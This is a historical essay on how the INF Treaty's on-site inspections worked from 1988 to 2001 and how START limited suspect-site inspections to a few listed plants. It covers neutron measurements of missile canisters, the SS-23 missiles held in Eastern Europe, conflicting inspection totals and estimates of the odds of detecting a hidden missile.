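Inspectors could search any place inside the boundary shown on the site diagram that was large enough to hold an item the treaty banned, such as a garage or a large crate. An agreed minute signed in May 1988 specified the smallest items to be used for this test. For Soviet sites, these included a single stage of the SS-23, 4.56 meters long, and the first stage of the SS-12, 4.38 meters long. For American sites, they were the second stage of the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile. The team had no right to search a large room if the host demonstrated that its door was too small for any banned item to pass through.

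The rules for containers depended on what the host said was inside. If it declared that a container held a banned missile, and the container was too small to hold two, inspectors could only look at it and measure it from outside. They did not need to open it, because the missile was already counted. If the host said that a container large enough to hold a banned missile did not contain one, inspectors could weigh it or look inside. They could not open or take apart the missiles.

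At a closed site, the host had to show that any large covered object the team found was not a missile, a stage or a launcher. It could do this by lifting part of the cover, by weighing or measuring the object, or in some other way that satisfied the team. The inspectors could ask for measurements but could not take them themselves.

Most of the equipment was ordinary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*, each American inspector had two measuring tapes, a plumb bob and a pi tape, which gives the diameter of a cylinder when wrapped around it. Each Soviet inspector had three tapes. Inspectors on both sides also had a flashlight, a compass and tamper-evident seals for doors and lids. Each team brought four heavy-duty scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector, and had to carry everything to the site by hand.

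Tapes and scales were useful because each side had declared the dimensions and weights of its missiles. During the baseline period, a team under Commander John Williams of the U.S. Navy checked these figures for the six Soviet missile systems. The host normally had to present at least eight to twelve examples of each type, and the inspectors picked one at random to measure and weigh. Other American teams then used Williams's figures as their standard. A stage that matched them could still have been a good dummy, but inspectors could use the figures to tell whether a cylinder found in a shed was the right size for an SS-20.

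The team had 24 hours for the inspection, not counting the briefing and the paperwork. The senior escort could agree to another eight hours, but neither side extended an inspection in the first three years.

### Photographs and ambiguities

Inspectors brought Polaroid cameras but were not allowed to use them. If the team leader wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print. The two sides chose Polaroids because they needed prints on the spot. The arrangement let the host control the framing and see what the inspectors were taking home, which must have made cameras easier to accept on a working missile base.

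Photographs were for unresolved "ambiguities," a term the treaty never defined. In practice, an inspector could raise any doubt that bore on compliance, such as a building that did not match its description in the treaty documents. The inspector first questioned the escort, who had to provide an explanation during the inspection. Under the agreed minute, if the inspecting party believed the ambiguity remained, the team could have the building or object photographed. The host could not refuse on the ground that it had already answered the question.

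The question, the host's explanation and the photograph then went into the inspection report. The inspectors could not declare a violation. Officials in the two capitals read the report and decided whether to pursue the question. Either government could raise it in the Special Verification Commission in Geneva if it thought the matter serious enough. Otherwise the ambiguity stayed in the report.

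This kept arguments at the site short. If an escort could not explain a strange shed to an inspector's satisfaction, he did not have to admit to anything, and they did not have to settle the matter before the 24 hours ran out. But the inspectors might be home for weeks before anyone decided whether the shed mattered, and by then the host could have changed its contents.

### The report, the flight home and the quota

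The team leader had two hours after the inspection to give the escort a factual written report in English and Russian. It listed the items the team had seen, with any measurements, photographs and the site diagram attached. A member of the escort had to countersign each measurement when the team took it, so neither side could dispute the figures later. The host could add written comments. The team leader and a member of the escort then signed the report, and each side took a copy. In practice, the two team chiefs usually signed.

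Inspectors could not talk publicly about what they had seen without their own government's permission, even after leaving the job. This did little to protect the host's secrets from that government, which was free to use whatever the inspectors told it.

After completing the paperwork, a short-notice team had to return to its point of entry and leave the country within 24 hours. Unlike baseline and closeout teams, it could not go on to another site, so each short-notice inspection required a new flight and a new message 16 hours ahead.

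Each inspection also used up part of the annual quota, which fell from 20 to 15 after three years and to 10 after another five:

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 60 + 75 + 50 = 185

The treaty sets the quota "per calendar year," although it entered into force on June 1. Harahan counts by treaty years, from June to May, which is the only way to reach the total of 185. No more than half the quota could be used in any one allied country, so the Soviet Union could inspect sites in West Germany at most ten times a year at first, seven from the fourth year and five from the ninth.

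The quota fell as the missiles were eliminated, and after the third year most of the sites open to inspection were former missile sites. An American speaker at a meeting whose proceedings the National Academies published gave the example of one in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium. American inspectors could return to it at any time during the 13 years of inspections. They had more reason to return to the SS-20 bases, because the Soviet Union could convert them into SS-25 bases under the treaty.

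### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

American negotiators worried that the sealed canister of a permitted SS-25, which had a range of about 10,500 kilometers, could conceal a banned SS-20. Inspectors could not rule this out by measuring the canister, because it was big enough to hold an SS-20 and the protocol allowed them to examine it only from outside.

The negotiators decided to tell the missiles apart by their number of warheads, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25. The plutonium in a warhead continually emits neutrons, and the fast ones pass through the canister wall, so a detector outside can measure the intensity of the emission. The Soviet Union agreed after considerable discussion to let inspectors take this measurement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

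The inspectors needed real neutron readings for comparison. The SS-20's three warheads were of a different design from the SS-25's single warhead, so it would have been risky to assume that they emitted three times as many neutrons. In the summer of 1989, Commander Williams took a special team to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and measured the emissions from missiles in their canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and these became the benchmark for all later inspections.

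The protocol called for the two sides to agree, within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, on how to use the inspection equipment. They did not formally agree on the neutron detector until December 21, 1989, more than 18 months after the treaty entered into force.

A team at a converted base set up its detector outside each missile canister in turn. The escorts watched, and both sides recorded and plotted the data, then compared each reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 percent, the missile was treated as outside the treaty. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister and show the inspectors that it did not hold a banned missile.

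A reading between 0.5*B* and 1.5*B* passed, where *B* is the SS-25 benchmark. Three warheads that each emitted as strongly as the SS-25's single warhead would have given a reading of 3*B*, twice the upper limit. Even if each SS-20 warhead had emitted only 60 percent as much, the total would have been 1.8*B*, still above the limit. The wide margin allowed for differences between individual warheads and between conditions at different bases. A reading outside the range only required the host to open the canister, and was not treated as proof of cheating.

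The test detected warheads, though, rather than the missiles the treaty banned, so an SS-20 from which the crew had removed two warheads might have given a reading close enough to an SS-25's to pass. An SS-20 with no warheads would have failed, because a reading near zero also differed from the benchmark by more than half.

The procedures addressed this weakness with a random check. After measuring all the canisters, the team could choose any one, and the host had to open it even if every reading had been normal. At a base with nine canisters, the number of missiles the Soviet Union had declared at Postavy, the team would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, or a one-in-three chance of finding one if there were three. Article XI did not limit how often a team could return to the same Soviet base within its annual quota, and three visits would have raised the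 chance of finding a single disguised missile to about 30 percent.

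## What INF inspectors did and found, 1988–2001

Soviet inspectors first used their right to short-notice inspections on September 27, 1988, four weeks after it took effect. A ten-person team landed at Rhein-Main Air Base, near Frankfurt, and stated its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*. Visits to Huntsville, home of the Redstone depot, and Cape Canaveral followed in April 1989. By June 1991 each side had used all 60 short-notice inspections the treaty allowed it for the first three years. None lasted longer than the standard 24 hours.

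Most inspections in those years were of other kinds, because both countries were busy destroying missiles and closing bases. In the first twelve months, American teams carried out 245 missions and Soviet teams 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year*. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American agency, could hardly believe the access his people had. In 1985, a Soviet sentry had shot dead one of his officers, Major Arthur Nicholson, at an empty tank shed in East Germany. Lajoie told the newspaper that Americans could now "literally put our arms around an SS-25 missile."

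The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives figures by type for the first six years:

| Kind of inspection, to June 1994 | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

American teams made more baseline, elimination and closeout inspections because the Soviet Union had more sites and more missiles. The short-notice figures are equal because the quotas were equal, and 105 is the full number the treaty allowed in six years (60 + 45). The portal figures are harder to interpret because inspectors were at both plants all the time.

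### Complaints and quarrels

Some early disagreements were about access. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, recalled that Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister for measurement. They said the missile became so unstable outside the canister that their own crews never removed it. They eventually gave way, and American inspectors measured and weighed the two stages separately with American equipment. In August 1988 Lajoie led a team to the Kapustin Yar test range to watch the first destruction of an SS-20. When a rainstorm interrupted the measurements, several inspectors sheltered inside the missile canister.

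American officials told the Los Angeles Times that by the first anniversary each side had accused the other of about half a dozen minor violations. Most accusations concerned one training missile or launcher each, which its owner had apparently lost track of. Soviet officials complained about an old Pershing 1A launcher, which turned out to belong to the West German air force and so fell outside the treaty. Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that the Soviet Union had moved quickly to resolve the American complaints and that he was satisfied there had been no violations.

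Spy satellites had found most of the stray items, which fits the Congressional Research Service's view that inspectors mainly confirmed what their governments already knew. The complaints are therefore little evidence of how good inspectors were at finding things by themselves.

The most serious quarrel over procedure took place at the gate of the Votkinsk plant. The United States wanted to X-ray missile canisters as they left, in case the Soviet Union was hiding SS-20s in casings made to look like SS-25s. Lajoie admitted that this was not the most likely way to cheat, since Votkinsk was the one place in the country where 30 Americans lived permanently. The X-ray machine cost between $6 million and $14 million and was months late. The treaty allowed inspectors to view only a "slice" of each missile, but a powerful enough beam could have revealed details of the rocket motor, including the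 composition of its fuel. Soviet officials asked for extensive test results before they would accept the machine, and American officials privately called these requests reasonable.

In early March 1990 three railcars carrying missile stages left the plant before the two sides had agreed that the scanner was ready. Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray them, so the team could inspect them only by eye and by hand. Baker protested in a letter to Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of meetings the experts agreed on technical steps that met the Soviet concerns without changing the treaty, and the scanner went into operation. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, dates the episode to March 1989, but the scanner had not reached Votkinsk by then, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported Baker's letter the following March.

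Short-notice inspections caused less trouble, and Richter found no record of a major problem with them in 13 years. In that time the Special Verification Commission met 26 times and the parties amended their working rules for inspections 16 times, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Much of the arguing therefore seems to have been about how to inspect.

### SS-25s in the open

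The United States also used its right to have SS-25s displayed for its satellites. In the first year it requested all six displays the treaty allowed, so that American analysts could check that no SS-20 was among them. In practice, the right applied only to Soviet missiles, because the United States had no comparable mobile missile.

These displays were useful because the United States could request one at an SS-25 base that had never held INF missiles, where its inspectors had no right to go. They were also useful because they began well before December 1989, when the two governments formally agreed on how to use the neutron detector at converted bases. Until then, the United States relied heavily on satellite pictures to tell an SS-25 base from an SS-20 base. The pictures could not show what was inside a sealed canister, so an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25 might have gone undetected.

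### The coup and the successor states

On August 19, 1991, two American inspectors from Votkinsk, Master Sergeant Gary Marino and Joe Murphy, were in Moscow to collect the weekly mail. As they left the embassy, tanks were rolling towards the Kremlin in support of a coup against Gorbachev. They fetched a camera from their hotel and returned to the crowd. According to the Federation of American Scientists' online edition of Harahan's history, they saw Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, climb onto a tank and call for resistance, and he shook their hands as he left.

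The coup failed within a week, but the Soviet government lost authority through the autumn and collapsed on December 25. Harahan writes that INF inspections "continued unimpeded" during these months. Portal monitoring went on at both plants, and the short-notice inspections took place as the treaty required. The United States canceled plans to monitor a nuclear test in Kazakhstan under a different treaty, but only because Gorbachev had suspended testing.

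One reason for this continuity may be that the hardest work had ended in May 1991, three months before the coup, when the two countries destroyed the last missiles. After that, the host only had to keep aircraft and escorts ready for about 15 short visits a year, mostly to places with no INF missiles left, and look after the monitors at one plant. Inspections would have been harder to keep up during a crisis in the summer of 1988, when American teams averaged two a day.

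After the Soviet break-up, the United States told all 12 newly independent states that it considered them bound by the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Six of them had sites open to inspection. Four of these, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, took part in the Special Verification Commission, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan stayed out with the others' consent. The United States and the four participating states signed a formal agreement to continue the treaty only in late 1994, Richter writes, so inspections went ahead without one for almost three years.

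Minsk, Kiev and Almaty became points of entry alongside Moscow and Ulan-Ude. This probably reduced the surprise of American inspections, since the hosts knew from a first message naming Minsk that the team would inspect a site in Belarus.

Several INF sites had been in the Baltic states, but these states never joined the treaty because the parties did not treat them as successors to the Soviet Union. Lajoie inspected one of the sites, at Jelgava in Latvia, in December 1988 and told a local reporter that his people would probably be back. Three years later Latvia was independent and had no duty under the treaty to admit inspectors.

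German unification in October 1990 put both sides' former bases in one country, and German officers escorted both American and Soviet teams. They recorded 74 inspections at 12 sites between 1989 and 1998, most of them before June 1991. Eleven of the sites passed to civilian use.

American inspectors finished their inspections in Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan before making their last visit to Russia in May 2001. The other side made its final inspection in the United States between May 14 and 18, and the right to inspect ended on May 31.

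Official totals for the whole period conflict. At a ceremony in Moscow on May 21, 2001, Steven Steiner, the American representative on the Special Verification Commission, said that the United States had made 540 inspections and the other parties 311 (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The State Department's fact sheet of five days earlier gives 851 American inspections and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. Since 540 + 311 = 851, the fact sheet's American figure is probably the combined total. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) then added 851 and 540 to reach 1,391.

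The agency's figures from 1994 support Steiner. Without portal monitoring, the United States had made 459 inspections by June of that year. Only short-notice inspections remained, and the quota allowed 80 more:

459 + 80 = 539

This is one fewer than Steiner's total. The same sum for the Soviet Union and its successors gives 275 + 80 = 355, well above his 311. If both sets of figures are right, the United States used essentially its whole quota to the end, while Russia and the other successors used only about 36 of their last 80 inspections. They had less reason to keep inspecting, because American officers were still checking SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, while no former American base held a similar mobile missile.

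A Russian Defense Ministry general gave totals of 440 Russian and 770 American inspections in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). These match neither Steiner's figures nor the fact sheet's, possibly because he counted portal monitoring differently.

### The chance of a visit

Suppose that the Soviet Union had kept one illegal missile at one of its 130 declared sites, and that American teams used their 20 short-notice inspections a year on 20 different sites chosen at random. The chance of a visit to that site within a year would have been:

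20 ÷ 130 = 15.4 percent

If the Americans drew a fresh set of 20 sites each year, the chance of at least one visit in three years would have been:

1 − (110 ÷ 130)³ = 39.4 percent

The calculation assumes that the missile stayed where it was and that all 130 sites remained open to inspection. Counting a visit as a detection also assumes that the inspectors would have recognized the missile. If they had never revisited a site, they would have covered 60 of the 130 in three years, or 46 percent. Soviet teams had far better odds because they had only 31 American sites to choose from. The same random method would have given them a 65 percent chance in one year and 96 percent in three.

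A larger violation would have been easier to find. If three of the 130 sites had held illegal missiles, inspectors would have had about a 40 percent chance of visiting at least one of the three within a year. This matters because a single missile would have had little military use, and a country hiding a useful number would have had to crowd them into a few places or accept a greater risk of discovery.

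Intelligence would raise the figures further, since inspectors would not choose sites at random. If satellite pictures and other evidence had narrowed the likely sites to 40, 20 visits a year would have covered half of them. A photograph of something odd at one base could have made a visit there almost certain.

If the host could have hidden or removed the missile before the team arrived in half of all inspections, the chance of detecting it within one year would have fallen from 15.4 to 7.7 percent, and the chance within three years from 39 to 21 percent.

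These figures understate what inspectors covered before June 1991, because they count only short-notice inspections. American teams visited all the declared sites in the summer of 1988 and had made more than 400 inspections by the end of May 1991. The calculation is a better guide to the next ten years, when short-notice inspections were almost all that remained. The quota fell to fifteen visits a year for the first five years and ten a year for the next five, which gives a 64 percent chance of at least one visit to a particular site over the decade, still assuming 130 sites. A cheater could reasonably have expected to keep a missile undetected for a year or two at a time.

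### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

Inspectors could not make short-notice inspections at unlisted sites. In March 1990 it emerged that three Soviet allies had been holding SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned, at such sites.

The Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s to the United States when it signed the treaty in December 1987, and another 39 by the time the treaty entered into force. American inspectors watched the destruction of all 239, which finished on October 27, 1989. A few months later East Germany, whose communist government had just lost power, said that it also had SS-23s and was destroying them. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that East Germany had already scrapped two launch platforms in February. Washington asked Moscow for an explanation after an East German news report about the missiles. Soviet officials replied that they had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia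 and Bulgaria, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990).

Estimates of the number of SS-23 missiles transferred varied for months. The eventual figure was 72, with 24 for each of three countries. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) dates the transfers to two years before the INF Treaty was signed.

Whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty depended on when it transferred the missiles to East Germany. The INF Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, so it did not cover missiles that already belonged to East Germany in December 1987. American officials said that a transfer after the signing would have been a violation. Moscow maintained that it had handed the missiles over earlier. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Bush administration was dissatisfied with this account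 in mid-March but had evidently accepted it by April. The article called the Soviet claim unprovable.

American officials also disagreed about the motive. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), some thought Moscow had made an embarrassing mistake and "lost" the missiles. Others suspected that the Soviet military had left them with friendly armies as a hedge against the treaty.

The harshest public criticism came from Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, accepted that a transfer before the signing would not technically have broken the treaty, but objected that the Soviet Union had withheld facts the United States needed when it decided whether to sign and ratify. He argued that Soviet officials must have consciously decided to leave out the missiles in Eastern Europe when they raised their count from 200 to 239.

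Hyde had been warning for some time that verification was failing, and he wanted Congress to be wary of START, so he had reason to interpret the affair in the worst light. His argument about the revised count also has a weakness, because if the missiles belonged to the allies, Soviet officials had no duty to list them. American officials had made the same argument about ownership when they dismissed the Soviet complaint about the West German Pershing launcher.

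But the Soviet case was less innocent. West Germany's 72 Pershing 1As were public knowledge, and Soviet negotiators pressed for their removal until Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them. While making that demand, the Soviet Union kept quiet about the 72 SS-23s it had given its own allies. The evidence supports Hyde's charge of hypocrisy.

Hyde's criticism of American intelligence was stronger. He wrote that the United States had no inkling of these missiles until the new governments in Eastern Europe disclosed them, and so had no earlier intelligence that could establish when the transfers took place. His account undermines part of Paul Nitze's defense of the treaty, which was that a hidden force would need trained crews and working bases, and that the United States would notice them. According to Hyde, some of the East German missiles were ready for combat, yet the United States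 had not noticed them.

The evidence better supports Nitze's other claim, that a small secret stock would have little military significance. The 72 missiles were about 4 percent of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed. Richter notes that in peacetime Soviet forces kept custody of all nuclear warheads for their allies' missiles. The East German SS-23s apparently carried conventional explosives, though Hyde reported that others had since questioned the Soviet assurance that they would have only conventional warheads.

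American inspectors had been close to some of these missiles but had no right to see them. The Soviet Union had declared six bases for SS-12s and SS-23s in East Germany and an SS-12 base at Hranice, in Czechoslovakia. An American team inspected the Hranice base in July 1988. The Soviet declaration did not include the local armies' own depots. Inspectors could have returned to all seven bases every month and counted every Soviet missile correctly without learning that the host country's army had 24 more.

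Neither a longer list of Soviet sites nor the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that American negotiators had proposed in March 1987 would have closed this gap. Such inspections would have covered any place in the United States or the Soviet Union, but not an East German army base. To inspect bases in the three allied countries, the United States would have needed their governments' consent or a treaty they had signed. A change of government in East Germany, not satellites or inspections, exposed the missiles.

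Because the allies were not parties to the treaty, it also gave the United States no right to require the missiles' destruction or to observe it. Germany destroyed the last of the East German SS-23s in November 1991, and the Czech Republic finished destroying its share in 1996. Bulgaria and Slovakia turned down an American request in July 1997. Slovakia kept its missiles until October 2000, and Bulgaria kept its missiles until October 2002, seventeen months after INF inspections ended.

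## How START limited suspect-site inspections to a few listed plants, 1988–1991

In the spring of 1990, while the United States was questioning the Soviet Union about the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, the two countries were also negotiating START. The new treaty would allow limited numbers of mobile missiles with much longer ranges. A government could therefore build them openly at one plant and secretly at another, and nobody could tell a secret missile from a legal one by its shape.

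START set an overall limit on spare missiles only for mobile launchers. The treaty text published by the U.S. State Department allows each side 250 of them, including no more than 125 for rail launchers. The American legal analysis *START I* confirms that spare missiles for silos and submarines had no such limit. Satellites could count silos, and a spare silo missile was of little use without one, but a crew could load a spare mobile missile onto a launcher in a forest. The treaty also limited spare mobile launchers to 110 and banned systems for rapid reloading.

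If a hidden assembly line had made two SS-24s a month, each with ten warheads, a year's output would have carried 240 warheads, more than a fifth of the 1,100 that START allowed on mobile missiles. The line would have taken a little over ten years to match the legal reserve of 250 missiles.

The treaty placed monitors at the gates of the assembly plants to check open production. The monitoring would extend to any future plant that assembled mobile ICBMs, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Every mobile missile also had to carry a unique identifier, so an illegal one would have needed a false identifier to pass an inspection at a declared base. But none of these rules would have exposed a missile assembled elsewhere and kept hidden.

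### From any suspicious place to a list

Two days after signing the INF Treaty in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev issued a joint statement on what START should contain. It called for short-notice inspections at places where either side thought the other might be secretly deploying, producing, storing or repairing strategic weapons. The negotiators still had to agree on the procedures. In principle, the statement revived much of the inspection demand that the United States had dropped in the INF talks a few months earlier.

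The inspection right in the treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991 was far narrower. It covered only the assembly of mobile ICBMs at plants on an agreed list. A government could request a visit to any other suspicious site but could not require one.

The treaty does not record which government asked for each of these reductions. Most likely, American officials were still unwilling, as in 1987, to give Soviet inspectors the access they would have liked for their own. The treaty's treatment of shipyards supports this. It lists a missile submarine being overhauled in a shipyard under the submarine's home base. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the negotiators did this to keep shipyards outside START. They thought that a yard could not adequately protect sensitive equipment and technology during an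 inspection, and that satellites could generally keep track of the submarines anyway.

American officials seem to have worried more about the places inspectors would see than about the inspectors themselves. START let each side object to a proposed portal monitor for any reason, but to a proposed inspector only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that inspectors raised fewer counterintelligence concerns than monitors because they stayed for less time and could move around less freely. A short list of plants fits this reasoning because it let each government decide in advance which buildings foreign inspectors might enter and prepare those buildings.

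Soviet negotiators also preferred a narrow inspection right. They had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, and in the START talks they objected even to wording that would have openly stated what inspectors were looking for.

### What "covert assembly" meant

Article XI, paragraph 5, let inspectors visit a suspect site to check that no "covert assembly of ICBMs for mobile launchers of ICBMs", or of their first stages, was under way there. Covert assembly meant secretly putting these together away from the plants where monitors counted production. Inspectors could not use this right to search for warheads, bombers, mobile launchers or submarine-launched missiles.

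To build a solid-fuel missile, workers fill a motor case with propellant, attach a nozzle and other parts to make a stage, and then join the stages. According to *START I*, both sides stated that they bonded the propellant to the case and did not use cartridges that could be inserted later. A secret workshop therefore could not have loaded a first stage on the spot with small blocks of propellant. It would have needed the whole motor, which is large and hard to disguise.

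The treaty let each side keep first-stage motors for mobile missiles only at listed places where it made, stored or tested them, and at the plants that assembled the missiles. Once a motor had its nozzle, it could be only at an assembly plant or a test site. It could leave the assembly plant only as part of a complete first stage or a complete missile.

At a suspect site, inspectors searched for mobile ICBMs, their first stages, and the motors of those stages. According to the American commentary on the inspection protocol, covert assembly required at least one of these. Inspectors therefore did not have to see assembly under way. If a plant contained none of these items, it was not assembling mobile missiles at the time of the visit.

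Soviet negotiators agreed to include the motors among the items of inspection, but said that for political reasons the treaty could not state that inspectors were looking for them. They pointed out that START did not limit the number of motors. The two sides settled on a euphemism for Soviet missile sites, where the rules on the size of objects that inspectors could examine refer to an "agreed percentage" of the length of the first stage. The treaty does not give the percentage because the Soviet delegation would not confirm what figure would correspond to the motor.

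The Soviet Union agreed to exhibit the first stage of an SS-25, and the United States that of a Peacekeeper, so that the other side's inspectors could measure the motor from the dome at one end to the dome at the other. The exhibitions were meant to confirm the dimensions given in an annex to the inspection protocol. Ministers agreed only in July 1991, the month the treaty was signed, that the SS-25 motor would set the size threshold for inspections of Soviet missile sites.

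The threshold decided which rooms and crates the inspectors could examine. A container counted as large enough to hold a reference object of length *L* and diameter *D* if it measured at least 0.97*L* by 0.97*D*. If the negotiators had used the full length of the first stage, a host could have hidden a bare motor in a slightly shorter crate, and inspectors would have had no right to look inside.

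### The plants

The list was in Annex I to the Memorandum of Understanding, the part of START that recorded each side's missiles and sites. Two fact sheets from the Federation of American Scientists, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union* and *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*, attribute the following six names to the memorandum. Both fact sheets are current to December 1997.

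| Side | Suspect site | Missile work there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Aerojet, Sacramento, California | Rocket motors, including second stages for Minuteman and Peacekeeper |
| United States | Hercules Plant #1, Magna, Utah | Rocket motors, formerly including those of the Pershing II |
| United States | Hill Air Force Base, Ogden, Utah | Repair and engineering support for ICBMs |
| Soviet Union | Petropavlovsk, Kazakhstan | Heavy machine building, formerly including SS-23 launchers |
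| Soviet Union | Zlatoust, Russia | Submarine-launched missiles |
| Soviet Union | Bershet', Russia | Facility near a base for rail-mobile ICBMs |

Other records support parts of the list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says that START specified three suspect sites for each party. A U.S. Department of Defense list of agreements reached in the treaty's commission includes one that removed Bershet'. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) includes the base for rail-mobile missiles at Bershet', which was separate from the suspect site.

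A plant that already made large solid-fuel motors would have been a convenient place to cheat. It has buildings set well apart in case the propellant explodes, equipment for moving heavy motors, and workers who know how to handle them. Its ordinary business also explains why motor-sized railcars come and go. A government would have needed to add only a hall to join the stages in. This is probably why Aerojet and Hercules were chosen.

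Hill was a repair base, where technicians could take missiles apart and reassemble them. It had three engineering models of silos, and START allowed a fourth so that the base could support four types of ICBM at once, including the Peacekeeper and the planned Small ICBM. Inspectors had no right to examine these models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. A repair base could legally hold missiles, so finding a Peacekeeper there would not by itself have proved a violation.

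Inspecting the three American sites for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs made sense only because START treated the Peacekeeper as a mobile missile. The United States had no ICBMs on mobile launchers.

On the Soviet side, the buildings and cranes at Zlatoust could presumably have handled an ICBM as well as a submarine missile. The treaty barred both parties from converting submarine-launched missiles into mobile ICBMs, so negotiators had evidently considered the overlap between the two types. Petropavlovsk had worked on a much smaller mobile missile system.

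The two sides had equal numbers of suspect sites, but American inspectors gained more new access than Soviet inspectors did. The Federation of American Scientists' list includes the factories at Petropavlovsk and Zlatoust only as suspect sites, so American inspectors apparently had no other way into them under START. All three American suspect sites also appear among the declared ICBM facilities, and Soviet monitors were already stationed at the Magna gate under the INF Treaty.

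### Changing the list

Neither side could add one of the other's plants to the list by itself. They could agree on changes to the memorandum in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or duties. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis does not address whether adding a suspect site would affect those rights or duties. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out of a factory could have argued that adding it would create a new right of entry.

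In 1995 the United States and Ukraine agreed to make Pavlograd a suspect site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But Ukraine was exchanging permanent monitors for occasional visits, so its consent is little evidence of whether a government would have opened a factory that inspectors had never seen.

Removing a plant also required agreement. The parties used the commission for such changes, as when its Agreement 51 took Bershet' off the list.

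A host might instead have tried to keep a plant on the list while redrawing its boundary to leave out one suspicious building. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* guarded against this by requiring each side to give the other a scale diagram of every listed suspect site within 30 days of the treaty's signature, showing its boundaries and road and rail entrances. Under rules the commission later adopted, a party that wanted to exclude a building shown on the diagram had to explain what it would do with the building. Both sides then had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the area the host was removing from the site.

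The diagrams were due by the end of August 1991. As signed, the treaty did not allow the first suspect-site inspection until 165 days after it entered into force, and it did not enter into force until December 1994. A host that was hiding something at a listed plant therefore had more than three years to move it.

### Asking to see an unlisted place

If American intelligence had found evidence of a missile production line at an unlisted factory, the United States could have requested a "visit with special right of access." The legal basis was Section III of the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* and Article XV of START, which set up the commission. These visits had no quota and were separate from the twelve types of inspection and exhibition that Article XI established.

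A government with an urgent concern about compliance began by asking for a special session of the commission. It had to describe the concern, including the kind of weapon involved, and propose a date and place for the session. It could also propose a way of resolving the concern, such as a visit to the facility or location where it believed the activity in question had taken place. The wording set no geographical limit on such visits and did not require the site to be on any list.

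The other side had seven days to reply. It had to accept the proposed date and place for the session or suggest alternatives, with any new date no more than ten days after the original. Under the protocol, it could also accept the proposed visit, offer a visit on different terms, or suggest another method, but this part of the reply was optional. If the two sides agreed on a visit, they could skip the session.

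A government that wanted to delay had plenty of room. Suppose that the United States sent a request on day 0 and proposed a session on day 14. The other side could have moved the session to day 24, and a special session could last 30 days:

14 + 10 + 30 = 54

At a listed plant, the host had to bring inspectors to the site within nine hours of the time set for naming it, but at an unlisted site it could have discussed access for almost eight weeks without letting inspectors in.

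The procedure still gave the accusing government more than an ordinary diplomatic complaint did, because it obliged the other side to answer quickly and to meet. Either side could also ask for more information, which the other had to supply within seven days without postponing the session. An ordinary session allowed 14 days for a reply. The sides also agreed to apply the commission's protocol provisionally from the day they signed START, initially for a year, so they could raise urgent concerns before the treaty entered into force.

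But a refusal carried no set penalty, and the commission kept its work confidential unless its members agreed otherwise. A government whose request was refused would have had to decide whether its evidence was strong enough to act on. If the evidence came from a secret source, describing the concern in the request might have revealed something about it.

START addressed one gap that the SS-23 affair had exposed. It forbade the parties to transfer strategic arms to third states, except under existing patterns of cooperation, which in practice meant American missile sales to Britain. It also forbade them to base such weapons outside their own territory. A Soviet ICBM in an East European depot would therefore have been a violation whoever owned it. The parties did not rule out visits outside their own territory if questions arose about temporary stationing abroad, but according to the Federation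 of American Scientists' analysis, the treaty gave neither of them a right to such a visit.

### The case for naming suspects in advance

The obvious objection to limiting inspections to listed plants is that a government planning to assemble missiles secretly could read the list and would choose a plant that was not on it. On this view, an inspection that found nothing at Zlatoust would show only that the Soviet Union had not cheated there.

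Defenders of the list could reply that it made cheating slower and more expensive even if inspectors never caught anyone. A country that wanted to cheat would have had to give up using the listed plants, which already had suitable buildings and staff, and perhaps build a new plant where satellites might see it.

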